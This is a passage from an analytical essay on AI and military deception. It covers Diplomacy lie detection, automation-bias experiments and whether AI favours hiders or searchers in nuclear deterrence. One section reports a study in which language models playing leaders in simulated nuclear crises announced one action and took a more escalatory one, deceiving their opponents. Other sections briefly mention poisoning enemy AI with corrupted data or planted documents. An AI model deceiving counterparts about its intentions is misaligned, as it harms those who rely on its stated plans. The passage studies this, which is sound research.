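Wongkamjan and colleagues tried a different approach, based on what the sender of a proposal would gain. They used part of Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how well each player would do after different moves. Suppose that Austria asks Italy for help and promises something in return. The method calculates three quantities:

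bait = Italy's prospects if it agrees and Austria keeps its word − Italy's prospects if it follows its own plan and Austria keeps its word

switch = Italy's prospects if it agrees and Austria keeps its word − Italy's prospects if it agrees and Austria betrays it

edge = Austria's prospects if Italy agrees and Austria betrays it − Austria's prospects if Italy follows its own plan and Austria carries out the same betrayal.

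If Italy's prospects are 5 under its own plan, 7 if Austria is honest and 3 if Austria betrays it, the bait is 2 (the gain over Italy's own plan if Austria is honest) and the switch is 4 (the difference between honesty and betrayal). If Italy's agreement raises the value of betrayal to Austria from 4 to 6, the edge is 2. An offer that scores high on all three is attractive to Italy, dangerous if false, and advantageous to Austria if it is lying. A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message.

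The researchers tested the method on 1,000 of Peskov's messages, 80 of which were lies, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024.

| Method | Lies caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and text combined | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| Language model judging each message | 55.1% | 9.5% |
| Language model comparing promised and predicted moves | 6.5% | 14.7% |

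When the language model judged messages directly, it flagged 45.5 per cent of them as lies. Only 8 per cent were lies, so its flags were of little use. It often treated a proposal as a lie because it differed from the moves Cicero predicted, although a player may have several reasonable moves. A current leading model might do much better.

The method based on gains raised 20 alarms, of which 19 were correct. The one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have profited from betrayal but kept its promise, which shows that a motive to lie does not prove a lie. The method also missed 61 lies, 41 of them in messages with no specific proposal to evaluate.

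On a larger collection of games that included Cicero as a player, about 73 per cent of the method's alarms were correct. Some decline was likely, because the earlier test produced one false alarm among 920 truthful messages, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of messages were lies, about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct.

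Even perfect lie detection would not expose every deception in Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue. Armies also have no equivalent to Cicero's estimates, which come from a game with fixed rules and a known aim.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models deceive and detect deception in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers. On each turn, each model forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Payne placed the actions on a scale where 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

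The models often deceived their opponents. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at escalation levels below 200, but between 200 and 500 they exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time overall. Some apparent deceptions were accidents, because the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one without notifying the opponent.

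The models were less reliable at detecting deception. Opponents rated Claude highly credible 51 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 52 per cent. These ratings were fair on average, since each model did what it had announced in roughly three turns out of four. But Claude became unreliable when the stakes rose, and its rating did not reflect this. Payne reports that its opponents failed to adapt even though the pattern was visible in their records. In one game, GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's behaviour to "poor self-calibration", mistaking what Payne considers a deliberate strategy for an honest error.

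Forecasts were often accurate in games without a deadline, but some failed badly when time was running out. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might conceal a real strike, yet forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne counts this as a serious failure, but the forecast was close to GPT-5.2's actual choice, a final nuclear warning that an accident again turned into war.

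The models never had to label individual announcements as lies, so Payne's results are not directly comparable with the Diplomacy scores. No people played the same crises, so it is unknown whether human leaders would have done better.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from an earlier nine-country survey,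 *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

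Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure may exaggerate their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, which is close to that total, so they may have included trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

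The cadets' training may explain their lower rate of automation bias, but the study cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that it was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Giving a tested adviser more weight is sensible if the tests were good, but tests that left out deception could lead officers to trust a system in the situations where it fails.

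In another experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to discount its recommendations, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this reluctance. An explanation based on planted reports could have the same effect, because it would accurately describe the system's evidence even though that evidence was false.

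Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Neither experiment included an enemy trying to fool both the machine and the person. In the West Point study, the main results came from rounds where participants could check the advice against a clear picture. An analyst who receives a summary of planted documents may have nothing comparable to check it against.

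### What cheaper prediction leaves to people

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes human judgement more valuable in war. They treat machine learning as a cheaper form of statistical prediction. A decision also requires data to predict from and judgement about which outcomes matter, and both become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) quotes their conclusion that data and judgement will become attractive targets for an enemy.

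The German commander who had to decide whether to move his reserves to Calais illustrates the argument. If the loss from keeping them halfway is m and the loss from moving them to the wrong place is w, he should move them only if the probability of a landing at Calais is greater than

1 − m ÷ w.

The losses in the earlier example, m = 2 and w = 10, give the threshold of 80 per cent. If a wrong move would lose the whole campaign and w is 40, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. A software estimate of 87 per cent is above the first threshold but below the second, so the right decision depends on how bad each loss would be, and somebody has to decide that.

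Judgement in this sense means weighing outcomes, which is a different skill from spotting lies. A commander with excellent judgement will still choose badly if the 87 per cent is based on false radio traffic. The argument also predates the wide use of language models, which can now recommend a course of action and explain why. Armies can delegate some judgement to them, but the commander remains responsible for the result.

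### When a second look helps

Human review helps most when the analyst has information the model lacks. An analyst might know that a supposed eyewitness was in another city, or might call a unit to ask whether it sent a message. The analyst can also open the original document and find instructions hidden in it. An analyst who reads only the model's summary depends on the same false evidence and may see even less of it than the model did.

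The chance that a false report gets past both is

P(machine misses it) × P(person misses it, given that the machine did).

Suppose a language model misses 30 per cent of false reports and an analyst working alone misses 40 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, 12 per cent of false reports get past both. If the analyst relies on the model's summary and so misses 90 per cent of the reports the model missed, 27 per cent get past both, and the human check achieves very little. Operation Fortitude would have been hard for any such pair to detect because its many false sources agreed with one another.

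The way an army divides work between AI and analysts can make this worse. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. That saves effort when nobody is trying to fool the AI, but a successful M-type deception makes the AI confident in the wrong answer, so no analyst would examine the false report.

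A headquarters could instead have analysts check a random sample of the confident cases, using sources the software has not seen. If they check 5 per cent, they will miss most individual false reports. But a large deception needs many reports, and exposing one can cast doubt on the others. With 40 false reports, the sample has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If analysts recognise only half of the false reports they check, the chance of exposing at least one falls to about 64 per cent.

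## Does better AI favour the side that hides or the side that searches?

Better AI helps both sides, and which one gains more depends on how much the searcher has to find. A drone operator hunting supply lorries benefits from every lorry he finds. A government that wants to disarm a nuclear-armed rival must find nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, and it cannot rehearse the whole attack. Most of the debate is about this second, much harder search.

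### The case for a transparent battlefield

American officers have long expected technology to end concealment. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and "target anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Christian Brose, a strategist at the weapons company Anduril, later said that the world was becoming "one giant sensor" in which hiding might be impossible, as quoted in Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*.

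Researchers have worked out this argument in most detail for nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called second-strike capability. The country can protect its missiles in hardened silos or hide them, and *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining both methods. Silos are in known places, so their survival depends on their strength. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) estimates that two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today, because missiles are more accurate. That makes hidden weapons, such as missiles on lorries and in submarines, more important.

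The next premise is that sensors are improving. Press lists drones, underwater vehicles and unattended ground sensors, which collect data that Cold War satellites could not, including vibrations and leaking vapours. Some can watch a site continuously instead of taking occasional pictures. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, adds in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that networks of commercial satellites can photograph the same place several times a day, even at night or through cloud. She expects the main nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide mobile missiles and submarines in 20 to 25 years.

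Frequent sightings matter because a launcher keeps moving. If it drives at speed v for a time t after its last sighting, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (v × t)².

A mobile missile launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 11,300 square kilometres an hour after it was last seen, but only 79 after five minutes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that in most public models of an attack on such launchers, the attacker locates each one roughly and then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. The size of the area matters because the attacker has a limited number of warheads. AI could shrink it by searching images faster than analysts can.

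In *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Modern War Institute, James Johnson expects AI to make the hunt for mobile nuclear weapons faster, cheaper and more effective.

But the hider can use the same formula. Launchers that drive twice as fast quadruple the area, as does netting over a road if it doubles the time between sightings. Winter-Levy and his fellow interviewee Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, mention both measures, and neither requires advanced technology.

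Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that radar satellites could look for the faint wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Winter-Levy doubts that such a network could cover the oceans. It would need a huge number of drones, which have limited endurance, and some sensors would have to be in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. A navy can also mislead listeners by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but Gottemoeller expects them to become vulnerable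 over roughly the same period.

Pimpale's main argument is about cost. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor costs 10 million, a country can always overwhelm its rival's defences by building more missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could do most of the engineering by the mid-2030s and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. If the price of an interceptor fell even further, to 100,000 dollars, while the rival's missiles still cost 1 million, the defender would have the advantage. The same could happen with surveillance satellites.

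This argument requires one side to have a large lead in AI and assumes that the hider's best response is expensive. Pimpale considers whether the weaker country could build more weapons, sabotage its rival's AI or negotiate a treaty, but not whether it could build decoys. A lorry carrying a fake missile might still cost less than the extra surveillance needed to expose it.

### Which data to distrust

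Edward Geist is the best-known critic of the idea that AI will make everything visible. He and Blumenthal predicted in a 2019 essay, *Military Deception*, that militaries would build "fog of war machines", programs that plan deceptions automatically. Geist developed the argument in a book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin separates the book's main lines of reasoning in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

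Geist first argues that more data cannot show which data to distrust. Suppose a satellite image places a launcher in one valley and an intercepted message places it in another. To combine them, an analyst needs a theory of how each might be wrong. He could look for more data to support the theory, but the enemy might have falsified that too. A wrong theory may make the combined estimate worse than if he had used no theory. The German analyst in the earlier landing example had this problem with radio traffic.

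Press replies that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve as engineers train it on more submarine and missile signatures. This reply is good where the signatures stay the same, but weaker where the deceiver adapts.

Geist's argument is also weaker when the searcher can check the truth independently. Soldiers who shoot down a drone can open the wreck, see whether it carried explosives and use the answer to correct their software. A country searching for nuclear launchers deep inside another country can rarely make such checks before a war.

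A deceiver need not make the false picture convincing, either. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated image that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They suggest that an army could create the same effect on a battlefield with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment. According to Insight Turkey's review of his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist calls a related idea "engineered multistability", in which the deceiver makes every sensor reading fit several contradictory explanations. This ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception could delay a searcher who had correctly concluded that something was wrong.

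### Too many combinations

The second argument comes from the theory of computation and would apply even if every sensor were honest. Suppose that several sensors each report ten vehicles, and software has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. For n vehicles and k sensors, the number of possible matchings is

(n!)^(k − 1),

where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Ten vehicles and two sensors give about 3.6 million matchings. A third sensor raises this to 13 trillion and a fourth to about 48 quintillion. Computer scientists know an efficient way to find the best matching for two sensors without trying them all. For three or more, they know of no method that is both exact and fast in every case. Missed vehicles and decoys add further possibilities.

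Extra sensors also provide evidence that rules out many of these matchings. But Geist argues, as Lin explains it, that the computing needed to use this evidence can grow faster than the computing available, so an answer may be useless because it arrives after the launchers have moved.

Lin makes two qualifications. First, the theory concerns the worst case, and most battlefields may be much easier. If ten lorries are a kilometre apart, almost any sensible program will match each report to the right lorry. Second, engineers can accept an approximate answer. Some approximate methods guarantee, for instance, a result within a factor of two of the best possible one, but only if the engineers' assumptions about the problem are right.

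Deception makes both qualifications less reassuring. An enemy can try to create hard cases, perhaps by driving launchers and decoys close together and then sending them in different directions. Geist and Blumenthal think he might also exploit the errors that approximate methods make. But he has to discover those errors and produce them with real vehicles on real roads, so he may not be able to create hard cases when he needs them.

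How good the approximation must be depends on its use. An artillery commander might be very pleased with a program that always finds at least half as many launchers as a perfect one would, but a government planning a nuclear first strike could not use it.

### Who gets to rehearse

The third argument is that the hider can experiment on his own forces. He can put different covers on a launcher, observe it with his own cameras and radar, and keep the cover that works best. The searcher has few real examples to learn from, and some of them may be misleading. Winter-Levy points out that a country could alter its missile tests when it expects a rival to watch, so that the rival's missile defences train on false data.

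Lin doubts that any nuclear power would let its weapons become vulnerable without responding. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and dropped strips of metal to create false echoes. When anti-missile systems appeared, missile designers added decoys. Geist argues that the hider will find AI most useful for developing such countermeasures.

The hider's advantage is limited because he needs to know what he is hiding from. A navy that tests its submarines only against its own hydrophones (underwater microphones) may not discover that the enemy has better ones. Press writes that at times during the Cold War the United States was following every Soviet submarine, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its submarines were. American forces could rehearse much of the search that a nuclear first strike would require, though not the strike itself. In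 peacetime they learned the submarines' routes, placed sensors at important points and practised following real patrols.

Part of the American success came from geography and noisy Soviet submarines, according to Winter-Levy. The Soviet boats had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The case still shows that a country's forces can lose their concealment without the country noticing. Because this happened before modern AI, the lesson does not depend on the more ambitious forecasts about satellites and quantum sensors.

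### Chinese plans to deceive AI

Defense One reports that in May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, recommended attacking an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on data include inserting corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle appears to radar or thermal cameras. To attack algorithms, troops would use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses or send it on fruitless searches. They would attack computing power with missiles and hacking, or flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to keep the enemy's processors busy. That last idea resembles Geist's second argument, since each false signal gives the enemy's computers more to sort out.

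These writings are good evidence of what Chinese officers think about, but not of what their forces can do. The Zhurihe exercise, in which decoy guns drew fire and exposed the attackers' positions, is only slightly better evidence of their capabilities. The account comes from official Chinese sources, which have reasons to make the trick look successful. Exercise controllers decided the losses, and the account gives no measure of how good the attackers' AI was. A stronger system, or an attacker who expected decoys, might have done better.

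China is also training its forces to search. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added false targets to its exercises so that pilots had to tell them from real ones. A Chinese study from 2024 proposes a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when they attack ships. *PLA Daily* has warned commanders against depending too much on technology and recommended war games in which they practise overruling bad advice from a machine. Chinese planners evidently do not assume that deception will always beat AI.

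### Hidden drones and false ones

Two recent operations show that hiding still works in a war full of sensors. One was Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, in which Ukraine hid small drones in lorries and used them to attack air bases deep inside Russia. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*, writes that the drones destroyed a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft, thousands of miles from Ukraine. The quarter-century covered by General Fogleman's prediction was almost over, yet no one stopped the lorries as they crossed Russia.

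The lorries looked like ordinary freight, and Russian police or cameras had good reason to take them for that. They did not have to defeat a sophisticated detector, and Singer does not report that Russia had AI searching for them. The operation was also a success for searching, because the Ukrainians knew where the aircraft were. Their hidden weapons destroyed large aircraft on open airfields, which are easy to find.

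Russia has meanwhile used decoys to wear down Ukraine's air defences. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* describes a factory that in late 2024 was building about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day. Decoys made up more than half of the drones flying towards Ukraine at that time, though the proportions may have changed since. The armed drones cost an estimated 50,000 dollars each, and the decoys cost less. Some decoys contained rags or foam, and some had a silver-painted foam ball to make them look larger on radar. Others carried a camera that helped Russia locate the air defences firing at them.

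Ukraine's radar operators could not tell the two kinds apart. An air force spokesman said that each drone was just a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude. Since any of the points could be armed, Ukraine tried to stop them all. Under such a policy,

cost per armed drone stopped = cost of one shot ÷ share of drones that are armed.

If one drone in five is armed, as in the factory's output, and each shot costs 100,000 dollars and always works, shooting down every drone costs 500,000 dollars per armed drone. That is still worthwhile if an armed drone would otherwise do 1 million dollars in damage. The decoys multiply the defender's costs by five even though he knows exactly how common they are.

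A better detector could reduce that cost. With these figures, the defender should hold fire when the chance that a drone is armed falls below 10 per cent. If that chance starts at 20 per cent, the defender needs evidence more than 2.25 times as common among decoys as among armed drones to bring it below the threshold. A difference in engine sound might provide that evidence, but faster analysis of the existing radar data would not if the data are the same for both kinds of drone. Russia could respond by giving both kinds the same engine.

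The Associated Press calculated that fewer than 6 per cent of drones launched since late July 2024 had hit an identifiable target. That figure understates the danger from armed drones because it includes decoys, which are not meant to hit anything. If half of the drones were decoys, the rate for armed ones could have been almost 12 per cent.

Neither operation was a direct contest between a leading AI system and a deceiver, so both support Geist's conclusion more than his explanation of it. Other evidence from Ukraine favours the searchers. The partly automated Hornet drones described earlier were doing heavy damage to Russian supply lorries in 2026, though they could miss many lorries and still succeed. On fog of war machines, Corn writes that militaries are rapidly developing generative AI for deception, but he gives no example of it fooling an enemy's targeting system.

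### What doubt does to nuclear deterrence

In a nuclear first strike, small failures matter far more. Suppose that a country has 100 hidden launchers, each with one missile, and that the attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability r. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

r¹⁰⁰.

At a success rate of 95 per cent, which would be exceptional in ordinary war, the attacker has about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent the chance is 37 per cent, and it reaches nine in ten only at 99.9 per cent. Missile defences can stop some of the surviving missiles, but if five survive and the defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each, there is still a 67 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

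The outcomes might not be independent. A breakthrough in sensing could expose all of a country's submarines together, as the Cold War example suggests. A clever decoy could also fool the attacker at many sites, and he might not find out until the country retaliated. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Any doubt would give the president a strong reason not to attack. Deception that creates this doubt could make nuclear war less likely, even if it often failed to hide individual launchers.

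Concealment that works does not help a government much if the government doesn't trust it. Press notes that even people who are sceptical about AI accept that countries will become less confident that their nuclear forces can survive. A government that fears losing its missiles may keep them on high alert or plan to fire them as soon as it detects an attack. Gottemoeller calls this a "use-or-lose" dynamic, although she thinks that equal vulnerability on all sides might be stable. Pimpale expects the fear to change policy before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors that would justify it.

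Deception also makes reassurance harder. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that if a country invited inspectors to confirm it was not preparing an attack, its rival might suspect the inspectors had seen a staged display. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that deterrence is more likely to fail when countries misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Better information would help prevent such misjudgements if the software producing it was reliable. The same improvement in AI could therefore make a first strike more tempting and a misunderstanding less likely.

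False alarms are the clearest danger. James Johnson warns that hackers could feed false signals into an early-warning system for incoming missiles. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is one in ten million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a million. If the system never misses a real attack, an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in ten thousand, and with the same false-alarm rate an alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be real. But if hackers or unusual military activity had raised the chance of a false alarm to one in a thousand, the chance that an alarm was real would again be about 9 per cent. Leaders who did not know about the change might retaliate for an attack that had never happened. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that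 leaders under stress are prone to automation bias.

Some ways of hiding could cause such alarms. Lalwani says that a country could destroy or disable its rival's satellites during a crisis and move its own launchers unseen. The rival would then have minutes or hours to decide whether the loss of its satellites was the first step of a nuclear attack.
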